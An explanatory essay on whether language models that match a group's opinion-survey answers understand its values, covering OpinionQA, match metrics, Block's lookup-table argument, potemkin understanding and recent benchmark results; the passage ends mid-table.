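# Whether matching a group's survey answers shows understanding of its values

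## How a model's answers are compared with a group's

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. It can answer multiple-choice questions, so researchers can give it an opinion poll and compare its answers with those of the people who took the same poll. They commonly score how closely the answers match. Some researchers use this score to check whose views a model reproduces, and others use it to judge whether a model could stand in for human respondents while a pollster tries out a questionnaire. Whether a close match is also a sign that the model understands what the group values depends first on what the score is calculated from.

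### The surveys

Much of this work draws on three surveys, of which the World Values Survey is the broadest. Researchers have run it in waves since 1981, in over 120 countries according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* overview, and they plan to finish the eighth wave in 2026. Interviewers using the questionnaire for the seventh wave (2017–2021) ask, for instance, how important religion is in the respondent's life, whether children suffer when a mother works for pay, and whether "greater respect for authority" would be a good thing, a bad thing or neither. They must also explain that there are no right or wrong answers, so a model's answers can only be compared with the record of how many people gave each answer.

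The other two surveys cover the United States. NORC's *About the GSS* describes the General Social Survey, which has asked nationally representative samples of adults about civil liberties, crime, morality, public spending and other topics since 1972. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel* describes a standing panel of roughly 10,000 adults. Pew selects the panelists at random, so nobody can volunteer, and sends one or two surveys a month, many to only about half the panel.

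From the raw answers researchers work out, for each question, the share of a group that chose each option. These shares are the group's opinion distribution on that question. They are not quite a head count. Some people are less likely than others to respond, and Pew sometimes recruits extra members of small groups on purpose, so each respondent $i$ carries a weight $w_i$ that corrects the balance. The share of group $G$ that chose answer $a$ is then

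$$P_G(a) = \frac{\text{sum of } w_i \text{ over members who chose } a}{\text{sum of } w_i \text{ over all members who answered}}.$$

Statisticians call a survey's opinion distributions, taken one question at a time, its marginals. The marginals show how popular each answer was, but not which answers came from the same people.

### Getting a distribution out of a model

Each person surveyed gives one answer per question, so a group's result is the share of people who chose each answer. To compare a model with the group, researchers need such shares from the model too, which they can get in three ways.

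The oldest of the three uses the model's answer probabilities. Before a model writes anything, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, turned 1,498 questions from Pew's panel into a dataset, OpinionQA. They gave each question to a model with lettered options and the word "Answer:" at the end, then read off the logarithms of the probabilities for A, B, C and so on. Their own illustration is a question about how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence, which they put to an OpenAI model of the time with an instruction to answer as a Democrat. The four logarithms were −0.6, −0.8, −13.4 and −14.8. Undo the logarithms, rescale so that the total is one, and the model's distribution comes out at about 55% "a great deal", 45% "a fair amount" and practically nothing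 for the other two options. (They treat "Refused" separately, because it has no place on the scale from a great deal to not at all.)

Repeated sampling is closer to what a pollster does. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) asked a model each of 193 World Values Survey questions 500 times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and counted the answers. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) collected 100 free-text replies per question without showing the model the answer options, then had a second model sort each reply into one of the survey's categories. The sorting adds its own error. In a check of 200 replies, it agreed with a human annotator's sorting 74% of the time.

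The remaining way is to ask for the percentages outright: here is the question, here is the group, state what share chose each option.

The three methods can give quite different distributions. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told models the exact bias of a coin and asked for a flip. The models' answer probabilities for heads and tails were far from that bias, while stated percentages or a written-out string of thirty flips came much closer. A poor match may therefore mean that a model lacks the information, or only that the researchers chose a bad way of getting it out. Grief-Albert and colleagues distinguish "emulation", which is producing individual answers that add up to a distribution, from "estimation", which is predicting the distribution directly. A correct estimate is knowledge about a group in the ordinary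 sense, the kind a good pollster has, while successful emulation is more like a crowd of actors whose answers together have the right proportions.

### Steering a model towards a group

By default, a model does not answer as a member of any particular group. The simplest remedy is persona prompting, in which the researcher describes the group in the prompt and tells the model to answer as a member. Williams and colleagues used the sentence "Please answer all questions as if you are" followed by, for Germans, "a person born and raised in the Federal Republic of Germany". Santurkar and colleagues tried stating the group membership in three ways: as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a short self-description, and as an instruction to play the part. For each question, they kept whichever form produced answers closest to the human ones. This rule favors the model, because researchers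 can apply it only if they already have the human answers.

Researchers can also add worked examples to the prompt. Meister and colleagues supplied the five most similar survey questions and the group's true percentages on each.

Fine-tuning goes further and changes the model itself through additional training. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) took 3,229 Pew questions, gave a model a group's name and a question, and adjusted its parameters until its answer probabilities were close to the shares Pew had recorded. They then tested it on Pew questions outside the training set and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey. Other models are fine-tuned on the group's own writing instead. OpinionGPT, one of the models in Williams and colleagues' comparison, was trained on Reddit forums such as one where people ask Germans questions.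 The difference affects what a later match can show, because a model trained on answer shares has been trained directly on what the score measures.

### Two distances

Suppose a question has $K$ options, and write $P(i)$ for the group's share on option $i$ and $M(i)$ for the model's. Total variation distance is half the sum of the gaps:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K} |P(i) - M(i)|.$$

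Total variation distance is the fraction of the model's answers that would have to move to another option for the two distributions to agree, so it runs from 0 to 1. It ignores how far apart the options are. If every human respondent answered "a great deal", a model that always answered "a fair amount" and a model that always answered "not at all" would both be at distance 1. Santurkar and colleagues gave this as their reason for not using it.

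They used the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far along the scale each answer has to travel. With $F_P(i)$ and $F_M(i)$ for the running totals of the two distributions up to option $i$, and options one step apart, the normalised version is

$$W = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i=1}^{K-1} |F_P(i) - F_M(i)|.$$

Dividing by $K-1$, the greatest possible distance between two options, keeps the result between 0 and 1 however many options a question has. The match score for a set of questions is the average of $1 - W$ over those questions, so a score of 1 means perfect agreement on every question.

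Researchers use both distances. Williams and colleagues use Wasserstein where the options have an order and total variation where they don't, while Grief-Albert and colleagues report both. Wasserstein distances from different papers may not be directly comparable. Grief-Albert and colleagues leave out the division, so their distances can go up to 3 on four-option questions.

An example with invented percentages shows the arithmetic. Take the item on greater respect for authority, with its three ordered answers.

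| | Good | Don't mind | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Model | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Gap | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Group, running total | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Model, running total | 40% | 80% | 100% |

Total variation is half of 0.10 + 0.10 + 0, or 0.10, so a tenth of the answers are in the wrong place. The running totals differ by 0.10 after the first option and by 0 after the second, so the normalised Wasserstein distance is 0.10 divided by 2, or 0.05, and the match score is 0.95. If the model's missing tenth went to "bad" instead, giving 40/30/30, total variation would still be 0.10. But the Wasserstein distance would double to 0.10 and the match score would drop to 0.90, because those answers would be two steps from where they belong instead of one.

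A score of 0.95 is less impressive than it sounds, because a "model" that ignored the question and the group and put a third of its answers on each option would score 0.85 on this item. An even spread also scores well on real data. On Grief-Albert and colleagues' 59 questions about economic matters, which had four options, it was on average 0.582 steps away from the human answers, a match score of about 0.81. Even a good model can't be expected to match the human answers perfectly, because two samples of the same population never agree exactly. Suh and colleagues measured both limits on OpinionQA questions and got a distance of 0.178 for an even spread and 0.031 for a fresh draw from the human respondents. A score of about 0.9 is hard to interpret without these limits, because only the range between them has much to do with the model.

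### What the score leaves out

The match score averages separate comparisons, one per question. On a ten-question survey, one model could score 0.95 on every question while another scores 1.00 on nine questions and 0.50 on the tenth, and both would average 0.95. If the tenth question is the one that sets the group apart from its neighbours, the second model has missed what matters most about the group but still gets the same match score as the first.

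Comparing answers one question at a time ignores how each person's answers are related. For example, one item in the World Values Survey is about whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce, and another is about whether employers should then put nationals ahead of immigrants. Two countries could each have exactly half their people agreeing with each item, but in one country the same half agrees with both, while in the other everybody who agrees with one rejects the other. A model that gives 50/50 on both items gets a score of 1 for both countries, though they are very different societies. The usual procedure doesn't collect the data needed to tell them apart. Williams and colleagues, who call matching of this kind "a low bar for success", put each question to the model in a separate prompt, as most others do, so answers to different questions don't come from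 the same simulated person.

The comparison also leaves out people's reasons for their answers. Two people may tick "disagree" for entirely different reasons, and the survey records the same code for both. The formula also treats a question that pollsters have asked and published for forty years the same as one asked for the first time. It needs a distribution of human answers to compare with, so it applies only to questions that some group of people has already answered.

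### Knowing, understanding and sharing

People who report a high match tend to shift between three claims. The most modest is that the model has accurate information about how the group answers. A high score is decent evidence for this if it is clearly higher than an even spread of answers would get, and better evidence if the model directly stated what percentage of the group chose each answer.

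Persona-prompted scores can't support the strongest claim, that the model shares the group's values. As Santurkar and colleagues point out, a model steered with personas can score high for several groups that disagree with one another, and nobody could hold all of those groups' values at once. A score without a persona comes closer to measuring a model's own leanings, but even then they don't treat models as having opinions. They describe models as reflecting the opinions of the people who helped make them.

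A high score shows that a model's answers match a group's, but not that the model understands the group's values. Anyone with Pew's tables of survey results could score a perfect 1 on every question about a group they had never met. Someone can also understand a group's values and still score poorly. A lifelong member of a church, for example, may be able to explain other members' convictions very well but have little idea what percentage of them would choose "somewhat" rather than "very".

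For judging these scores, understanding a group's values means being able to relate the group's views to one another, predict its views on new cases, and give members' reasons for them. Each ability suggests a richer test than matching answers. Researchers can check whether a model's answers to different questions correlate in the same pattern and with the same strength as members' answers. They can give the model a question or dilemma whose answers it cannot have seen or copy from a similar item, and compare its prediction with what members then say. They can also ask the model to explain why members hold a view, and compare its explanation with the reasons members give.

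## Why the same answers can come without understanding

Suppose a pollster asks two groups whether the law should let a doctor help a terminally ill patient die if the patient asks, and 60% of each group say yes. Supporters in the first group think people have a right to decide how their own lives end. Supporters in the second want to spare patients a slow and painful death, and care much less about who decides.

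The pollster then adds two cases. In one, a healthy person is tired of life and has wanted to die for years. In the other, a patient in severe pain can no longer express a wish and never left instructions. If every supporter sticks to their one reason and every opponent stays opposed, the groups' answers no longer match.

| Share in favor of letting the doctor help | Autonomy group | Suffering group |
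|---|---|---|
| Terminally ill patient who asks to die | 60% | 60% |
| Healthy person who is tired of life | 60% | 0% |
| Patient in severe pain who cannot express a wish | 0% | 60% |

Real groups are messier, since many people hold both reasons at once. Still, a model that predicts 60% for both groups on the first question gets a perfect match score, even if it swaps the two groups' reasons or has no information except the number 60. The difference shows up only in the added cases, where a model with the reasons swapped gets all four new percentages wrong and a model that repeats 60% everywhere gets two of the four right by luck.

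Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, state the distinction formally. Their value problem is to predict $P(j \mid q, \pi)$, the shares of a population $\pi$ that would give each judgment $j$ on a moral question $q$, which is the same task as matching an opinion distribution. Their norm problem is to produce a judgment together with a justification $r$ that validly derives it from a moral theory $T$ and the relevant features of the case. A model can solve either problem and fail at the other. Kierans and colleagues have theories from moral philosophy in mind, but a group's own principle can take the place of $T$. For example, the conclusion that the law should let the doctor help follows from "people may decide how their own lives end" and "this healthy person has long wanted to die".

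Two people who both care a great deal about harm can reach opposite verdicts. A utilitarian adds up the harm to everybody affected, while a follower of Kant refuses to use a person merely as a means, even if doing so would reduce the total harm. A questionnaire about broad values therefore can't establish which verdicts people would reach, nor can a poll of their verdicts establish their reasons. Yet Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar observe in *Beyond Verdicts* that evaluations of models' moral competence have focused mainly on whether models match human judgments.

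### Understanding as a set of abilities

If a correct percentage isn't enough, it would help to have a list of what is. The philosopher Alison Hills (2009), in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, offers one. Let $p$ be a moral claim and $q$ the reason why it is true. Someone who understands why $p$ can, in the right circumstances:

1. follow another person's explanation of why $p$;
2. explain why $p$ in their own words;
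3. conclude from $q$ that $p$, or that $p$ is probably true;
4. conclude from a similar reason $q'$ that a similar claim $p'$ is true;
5. give $q$ as the explanation when told $p$;
6. give $q'$ as the explanation when told $p'$.

Hills uses the list to separate understanding from knowledge that a person has only heard from someone else. Suppose a member of the autonomy group tells a visitor, "We support assisted dying because your life is your own." If the member is reliable, the visitor now knows why the group supports it and can repeat the reason. But if the visitor has no idea what the group would say about the healthy person, the visitor lacks the fourth ability and, on Hills's account, does not yet understand.

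The list needs one adjustment to apply to groups. Hills is concerned with why something really is right or wrong, so $p$ has to be true. Understanding a group's values only requires that $q$ be the members' actual reason, whether or not it is a good one. A historian can understand why a sect forbade dancing without thinking dancing is wrong.

With that change, the abilities match the richer tests fairly well. Asking a model for the group's reasons tests the second and fifth. Asking about new cases tests the fourth, and asking for the reason behind a verdict on a new case tests the sixth. A weaker test of the third is whether the answers of the model's simulated members correlate as real members' answers do. If people hold $p$ because of $q$, those who accept $q$ should accept $p$ more often than those who don't. This correlation is weaker evidence than the ability itself, because two answers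 can also correlate for reasons unrelated to their content, such as a party campaigning for both. Frequency matching tests none of the six, because each involves a link between a claim and a reason, and an opinion distribution contains only the claim and how many people accept it.

Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, argues that the list is too narrow, partly because it leaves out what people learn from first-hand experience. A nurse who has sat with many dying patients may see at once which cases will trouble her colleagues but be unable to explain how she knows. If Sliwa is right, a model that explains badly might still understand. Sliwa also holds that understanding consists of having enough moral knowledge, while Hills holds that it is a different kind of achievement. On Sliwa's view, a model that only matches a survey differs from one that understands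 in how much it knows, but the difference is still large. The 60% figure is one fact about the autonomy group, and it takes many more to distinguish the group's reason from others its members might have had.

### Answers from a table

Hills's abilities all show in what a person says, so they leave open whether a system could say all the right things and understand nothing. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that it could. He was arguing against a view inspired by Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In the version of this view that Block considers, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason at all, rather than being clever.

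His counterexample is a machine that stores a very long list of conversations. English has finitely many words, so people can type only finitely many sequences of sentences in an hour. A large team goes through these sequences and keeps those in which every second sentence is a sensible reply to what came before. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write down what one particular person would say (Block suggests his Aunt Bertha). When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the stored sequences that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge then types C, the machine looks for sequences that begin with A, B and C, and it continues this way until the hour is up. It responds sensibly to everything. According to Block, it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and any wit in its replies is the wit of the programmer who thought of them.

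Nobody could build the machine, because it would need around $10^{1500}$ sequences by Block's estimate, which comes from a rough guess of $10^{15}$ meaningful twenty-word sentences and a hundred sentences to an hour. Block argues that he doesn't need to build it, because his opponents are making a claim about what intelligence is, and a single conceivable exception refutes such a claim.

The table imagined in the argument is far-fetched in general but would be easy to build for surveys. A table of answers to 193 World Values Survey questions in a hundred countries would have 19,300 rows and fit in a spreadsheet. It would get a perfect match score, as would a person copying answers from Pew's tables. How well copying does on the benchmarks researchers actually use is an empirical question.

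Block argues that good answers do not guarantee intelligence, because how a system produces them also matters. To answer the objection that he has redefined "intelligence", he tells a story that he was told is true. A man plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly by copying each one's moves against the other. When people find out, they stop admiring his chess, without changing the meaning of any word.

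Block's argument proves less than people sometimes think. He says he has no account of which inner processes would be enough for intelligence, beyond a certain "richness" that his machine lacks. He also insists that beings with a very different psychology from ours could be intelligent. His example is Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, and he calls it chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent because their minds work differently. So working differently from a brain does not by itself count against a language model. Block's argument also doesn't show that a language model is a lookup table. For any given survey question, a model may be recalling published percentages from its training data (contamination) or working out the answer from other information about the group, and researchers have to find out which.

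*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, disputes even the part he claims to have proved. It locates the machine's failure in its linguistic behavior, not in the processes inside it. The survey table shows why someone might think so. The table has no row for a question about the healthy person who is tired of life, and a researcher can discover this by asking the question, without opening the file.

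### Why a short exam works for people

Exams, like surveys, never cover everything, but teachers still trust them. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain why that trust is reasonable when students take the exam but may not be when models do.

A concept, in their framework, is a set of rules for sorting examples. Write $X$ for all the pieces of text that bear on the concept. An interpretation is a function $f$ that gives each piece of text the value 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and 0 if it isn't, and $f^*$ is the correct interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get haiku after haiku wrong in the same way. Let $F_h$ be the set of interpretations that people actually have,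 right and wrong. A keystone is then a smallest set of questions $S$ such that

$$\text{if } f \in F_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S, \text{ then } f = f^*.$$

Suppose people could misunderstand haikus in only two ways, by thinking the lines have five, eight and five syllables or by thinking any three-line poem is a haiku. A single question would then be a keystone, namely whether a poem with lines of five, eight and five syllables is a haiku. A student with either misunderstanding would say yes, so a student who said no must understand the concept correctly.

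The inference is guaranteed only for interpretations in $F_h$, those that people might have. A model might have an interpretation that no person has, for example one that is right about every poem except those that mention snow. The model would pass the exam but get the snow poems wrong, and no teacher would think to check for that error. Mancoridis and colleagues say that a model has potemkin understanding, named after the facades of Potemkin villages, if $f(x) = f^*(x)$ for every $x$ in a keystone but $f \neq f^*$. Exams written for people are valid tests of models if models misunderstand concepts only in the ways that people do.

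The team started with definitions because they assumed that a person who can define a concept clearly can also use it. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias, and the definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. Each model then had to judge whether examples fitted the concepts it had defined correctly, write its own examples, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. The literary examples included entries from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended, so that the models wouldn't recognise them.

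The models failed about 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. When judging examples, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time. The paper reports this failure rate as 0.55 because it doubles the figure so that 1 represents guessing. In one of the paper's illustrations, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explains that an ABAB rhyme scheme rhymes alternate lines, but then fills the gap in such a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly says that the word doesn't rhyme.

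A second experiment tested whether the models agreed with themselves. Each model had to produce an example, or a deliberate non-example, of a concept and then classify it in a separate query. With the doubling again removed, the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time, ranging from under 2% for OpenAI's o3-mini to almost a third for GPT-4o. In a third experiment, the models wrote new questions related to exam questions they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. The grades differed from the expected ones in about 31% of cases. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this figure as a lower limit because it misses cases where a model wrongly approves its own mistake.

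These rates are for models from 2024 and early 2025, and there is no reason to expect newer models to have the same ones. The definition is also very strict, since a single wrong answer makes $f$ different from $f^*$, and people who understand haikus sometimes miscount syllables. People might fail the tasks too. The team responds with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, but this is weaker evidence than people's scores on the same tasks. A better keystone might help, but when the team added correctly classified examples to the definition, performance on further examples improved only modestly.

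Matching a group's survey answers is a worse test of understanding than giving a definition, since even people can get the percentages right by looking them up. Explanations are also an imperfect test, because a model could state the autonomy group's principle perfectly and still get the case of the healthy person wrong, much as GPT-4o did with the rhyme. A good explanation of a group's reasons is stronger evidence of understanding if the model also applies those reasons correctly to cases it hasn't seen.

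### Performance and competence

In February 2026, Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, published a paper in *Nature* on how to test the moral abilities of language models. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, says in UAB Reporter (2026), a news service of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, that "you can perform well but not understand." He distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

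In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) define moral competence more loosely than May does, as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. Someone who reliably did the right thing for irrelevant reasons could count as competent under their definition but not under May's.

Competence in May's sense is hard to measure in models because their training data contains the well-known moral dilemmas and what people have written about the answers. When a model gives a good answer, a researcher can't easily tell whether it reasoned about the question or reproduced a pattern from the training data. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. It is worse for published surveys than for dilemmas, because the training data may contain the surveys' results in exactly the form the researcher will score.

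They first propose testing models with questions that no model can have seen, written to expose a system that guesses what people want to hear. One question involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. They also want researchers to repeat each question in different words and formats, because small changes can alter a model's answer. In one case they cite, models gave substantially different and sometimes opposite answers to identical questions, depending on whether researchers offered multiple-choice options or asked for a brief answer in the model's own words.

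Finally, they propose varying both morally relevant and irrelevant details of a case. For example, planning a surprise party makes it acceptable to lie to one's spouse, but the day of the week doesn't matter. A competent model's answers should change with the first kind of detail but not the second.

This last idea has to be adapted for groups, because they differ over which details matter. Whether the person who wants to die is healthy is decisive for the suffering group but irrelevant to the autonomy group. A researcher could therefore change that one detail and see whether the model's estimate changes only for the suffering group. General moral sense won't produce this result, and neither will the original 60%. The model needs something that connects each group with its reason. Haas and colleagues make a related point when they say that morality varies across cultures and that the world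 may need culturally specific tests of competence.

### The case for judging by answers

According to all of these arguments, good answers might mislead, but people also judge one another's understanding by them. When an anthropologist comes back from ten years in a village, colleagues ask about marriages, debts and insults, and the villagers read what the anthropologist has written about them. If the answers hold up in one unforeseen case after another, everyone accepts that the anthropologist understands. Nobody asks to inspect the anthropologist's brain first, so it seems unfair to demand more of a machine.

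Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) recount in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that Descartes held the fitting use of words to be the only reliable outward sign of thought. He granted that a machine might utter certain words in response to certain stimuli, but he thought no machine could respond appropriately across the endless variety of situations that people deal with. Turing also treated typed conversation as a way to probe many abilities at once. Freire and colleagues add that he did not claim success in his game was logically sufficient for thought.

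Other philosophers have gone further and denied that there is anything behind the answers. Block quotes two of them. Gilbert Ryle held that when we ask whether a performance is intelligent, we are asking about "capacities, skills, habits" and not about causes. Michael Dummett thought that if a robot behaved in all the ways essential to speaking a language, we could attribute an implicit grasp of meaning to it "with as much right as to a human speaker". In Daniel Dennett's version, the best way to predict and explain what some systems do is to treat them as having beliefs and goals, which he calls taking the intentional stance. On dispositional accounts like these, understanding a group's values means being able to get them right over a wide enough range of cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few people call themselves behaviorists today. But experimental psychologists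 still have to define what they measure in terms of something they can observe, and so does anyone who tests a model.

The earlier examples are less of a problem for this view than they may seem. A model that gives 60% for both groups but then goes wrong on the healthy person lacks the right dispositions, as do the spreadsheet and a model that can define rhyme but can't rhyme. In each case the first test was too narrow, and a wider one exposed the failure.

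Some people think that current systems already pass wide tests. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* calls them "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human" and invites doubters to try the best models on any moral problem, from philosophical hypotheticals to their own dilemmas. The invitation is fair, and people who judge by older models should accept it, but it has weaknesses as a test. Philosophers have probably already written about a reader's favorite hypothetical, so the facsimile problem still applies. People are also easily impressed in conversation. Block recalls Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father" and replying with stock questions. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Today's models are far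 more capable than ELIZA, but people judging them can still be too easily impressed. The essay is also about how well models reason morally, which is different from how well they can tell what a particular group thinks and why.

We judge people's understanding by their answers too, but we also know roughly how people learn and what mistakes they make. That is why a few questions about haikus are enough to tell whether someone understands them. Mancoridis and colleagues' framework makes this assumption explicit, and we can't take it for granted with a model. The same ten correct answers can therefore fairly count as good evidence that a student understands but poor evidence that a model does. Someone who holds a dispositional view can accept this and conclude that models need longer and stranger tests than students do.

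### Breadth, or something more

Much of the disagreement is about how wide a range of cases a test should cover. Potemkin understanding is defined by a model's verdicts, although the term sounds like a claim about what goes on inside the model. Since $f$ is a function from pieces of text to verdicts, a model with $f = f^*$ on every piece of text would have the correct interpretation, whatever the mechanism. Mancoridis and colleagues object that exams sample too little of $X$, and a follower of Ryle could fully agree. May's idea of competence does refer to what an answer is based on, but the tests that he and his co-authors propose, with new cases, changed wording and changed details, all test what the model says.

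Block is the one who rejects the dispositional view in principle. His machine gets everything right for an hour, and he still says that it isn't intelligent. Dennett suggested to him that the view could be repaired by requiring a system to give sensible answers without searching through a number of possibilities that explodes as the conversation gets longer. Block thought this conceded his point, since it puts a condition on what happens inside the system. He also thought the repair failed, because a requirement to postpone the explosion may admit a cut-down version of his machine, while a requirement to avoid it altogether may exclude human beings.

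Testing a system on new cases does much of what Dennett's repair was meant to do, because a table of poll results can't contain the answer to a question that no pollster has asked. A team could write down in advance what each group would say about every possible case only if it already understood the groups, and that understanding would belong to the team, just as the intelligence in Block's machine belongs to its programmers. But new cases rule out only the table. A system might still use some other shallow method to derive new answers from old ones, and Block doubts that all the unintelligent ways of giving sensible answers have anything interesting in common that one could test for.

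Both sides can therefore agree that matching a group's answers to published survey questions isn't enough to show understanding, and that a model should be tested on cases it can't have seen. They would disagree about a model that passed every such test anyone could devise. Block would still want to know how the model produced its answers, and could conclude from its inner workings that it understood nothing. On the dispositional view, those inner workings would matter only as evidence of where the model might go wrong next.

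## What the matching scores have shown

A match with published answers can show how much information a model has about a group, but it isn't enough to show understanding. The first scores were poor. Later scores are better, partly because the models have improved and partly because researchers have found better ways to question them.

### The first scores

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on OpinionQA. When the prompt named no group, none of the models came very close to American public opinion. Pew's results for 60 groups, such as Democrats, Mormons and people over 65, were all closer to those of the public as a whole than any model's answers were. Most of the models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ from each other on climate change.

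Persona prompting helped only a little, even though the team kept the best of three prompts for each question. They tried it for 22 groups on 500 questions that divide Americans. Most models' answers moved towards those of the group in the prompt, but usually by a similar amount for every group, so the groups that a model had matched worst stayed behind the others.

OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, often the most popular one among liberals and moderates. Its approval rating for Joe Biden, for example, was over 99%. A researcher who looked only at each group's most popular answer would therefore have concluded that the model represented Democrats very well, although Democrats' answers vary far more than the model's did.

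Santurkar and colleagues called OpinionQA a probe, not a benchmark. They wanted developers to use it to find out whose opinions a model reflects, but not to train models to maximize their scores, because a model that matched people perfectly would also reproduce their prejudices. Later researchers have built its questions into benchmarks, usually to measure how well a model can imitate a group on request.

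A team at Anthropic soon did the same for other countries. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) put 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey to one of the company's models. By default, the model's answers were closest to those of the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't bring the answers closer to those of people who speak them. Asking the model how someone from a particular country would respond did bring its answers closer to that country's, but the answers sometimes reflected stereotypes.

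One of the survey questions is whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31% of Russians say it is unacceptable and 42% say it is acceptable. When Durmus and colleagues asked how a Russian would answer, the model assigned a probability of 73.9% to "unacceptable" and 0.5% to "acceptable". Its explanation was that traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity rule out sex outside marriage. But about 31% of Americans also chose "unacceptable", so that answer doesn't distinguish Russians from Americans. The researchers suggest that the model may have had too little training data about particular countries and so learned only "superficial associations" between countries and values.

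### Newer models and a stricter score

The match scores in these early papers are hard to read because an even spread of answers already does well. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, use a score that takes this into account. If $P$ is the group's distribution, $Q$ the model's and $U$ an even spread, the score is

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TV}(P,U)}\right).$$

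$S$ is 100 for a perfect match, 0 for an even spread and negative for anything worse. (In practice the divisor is the average of $\mathrm{TV}(P,U)$ over a whole dataset, because the formula would divide by zero when people's own answers are evenly spread.) In the invented example about respect for authority, the group answered 50/30/20 and the model 40/40/20. The model's total variation distance was 0.10 and an even spread's is about 0.167, so $S$ is 40. The same answers had a match score of 0.95.

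Hu and colleagues tested 45 models on 20 datasets, which include opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, gambles, personality questionnaires and ratings of jokes. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first with 40.80, meaning its error was about 60% of the error from predicting an even spread of answers. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below 0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, and developers have released much stronger models since. Scores rose steadily with model size within each family, so today's best models may well do better.

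The models did best on ordinary opinion surveys and worse at predicting people's choices in gambles and moral dilemmas. On questionnaires about conspiracy theories and Machiavellian attitudes, even the best models often did worse than a guess that answers were spread evenly across the options. Hu and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful and harmless makes it harder for them to produce such answers. If so, a low score on these questionnaires may come from what developers have trained a model to avoid rather than from a lack of information about people.

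Scores were also lower for particular groups than for whole populations. When the prompt described a group by how religious its members are, the score was 9.9 points lower than for the general population on the same questions. The drop was 5.0 points for groups defined by politics and only 1.2 for men and women. The team had picked questions on which groups differ a lot, so the drop on an average question is probably smaller. Still, religion and politics are where one would most expect groups to differ in their values, and the description should help a model that understood those values predict the group's answers.

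In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked eight models for percentages on 144 World Values Survey questions across 66 countries. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest average match score, 0.862. Much of that score may be what any set of moderate answers would get, since an even spread across the answers scored about 0.82 on Suh and colleagues' OpinionQA questions. Scores also differed between countries. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, they ranged from 0.897 for the United States to 0.786 for Egypt, and China was not among its best matches.

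The models had no persona when they produced these scores. To bring their answers closer to those of a particular country, Liu and colleagues told them to answer as its people, translated the prompt into its language, and gave them the country's real percentages on five other questions. The table gives match scores averaged over the eight models.

| Prompt | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| English, no country named | 0.812 | 0.841 |
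| The country's language, no country named | 0.837 | 0.861 |
| English, with a persona | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| The country's language, with a persona | 0.859 | 0.877 |
| The same, with five real examples | 0.877 | 0.890 |

For China, the combined methods remove about a third of the original error. Translation improved the match in over 82% of the newer study's 240 comparisons, but it had failed to do so in the 2023 study. The newer study used the survey's official translations, while the older one had the model translate the questions. The newer study also asked the model for percentages instead of using its answer probabilities. Because it tested newer models too, it isn't clear which change improved the results.

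Liu and colleagues also compared GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with three successive waves of the survey, using 75 questions common to all three. For countries that the models already matched fairly well, their answers were closest to those from 2017–2022 and further from those from 2005–2009. Any information the models have about public opinion seems to be fairly up to date.

### Describing a group and sampling from it

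How researchers ask can matter more than which model they ask. Meister and colleagues took models from 2023 and 2024 and compared their answer probabilities, their stated percentages, and strings of thirty answers that they wrote out as if from thirty members of the group. The questions came from OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and a new survey about books. These are the average total variation distances, so lower is better:

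| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probabilities | 0.455 | 0.550 | 0.495 |
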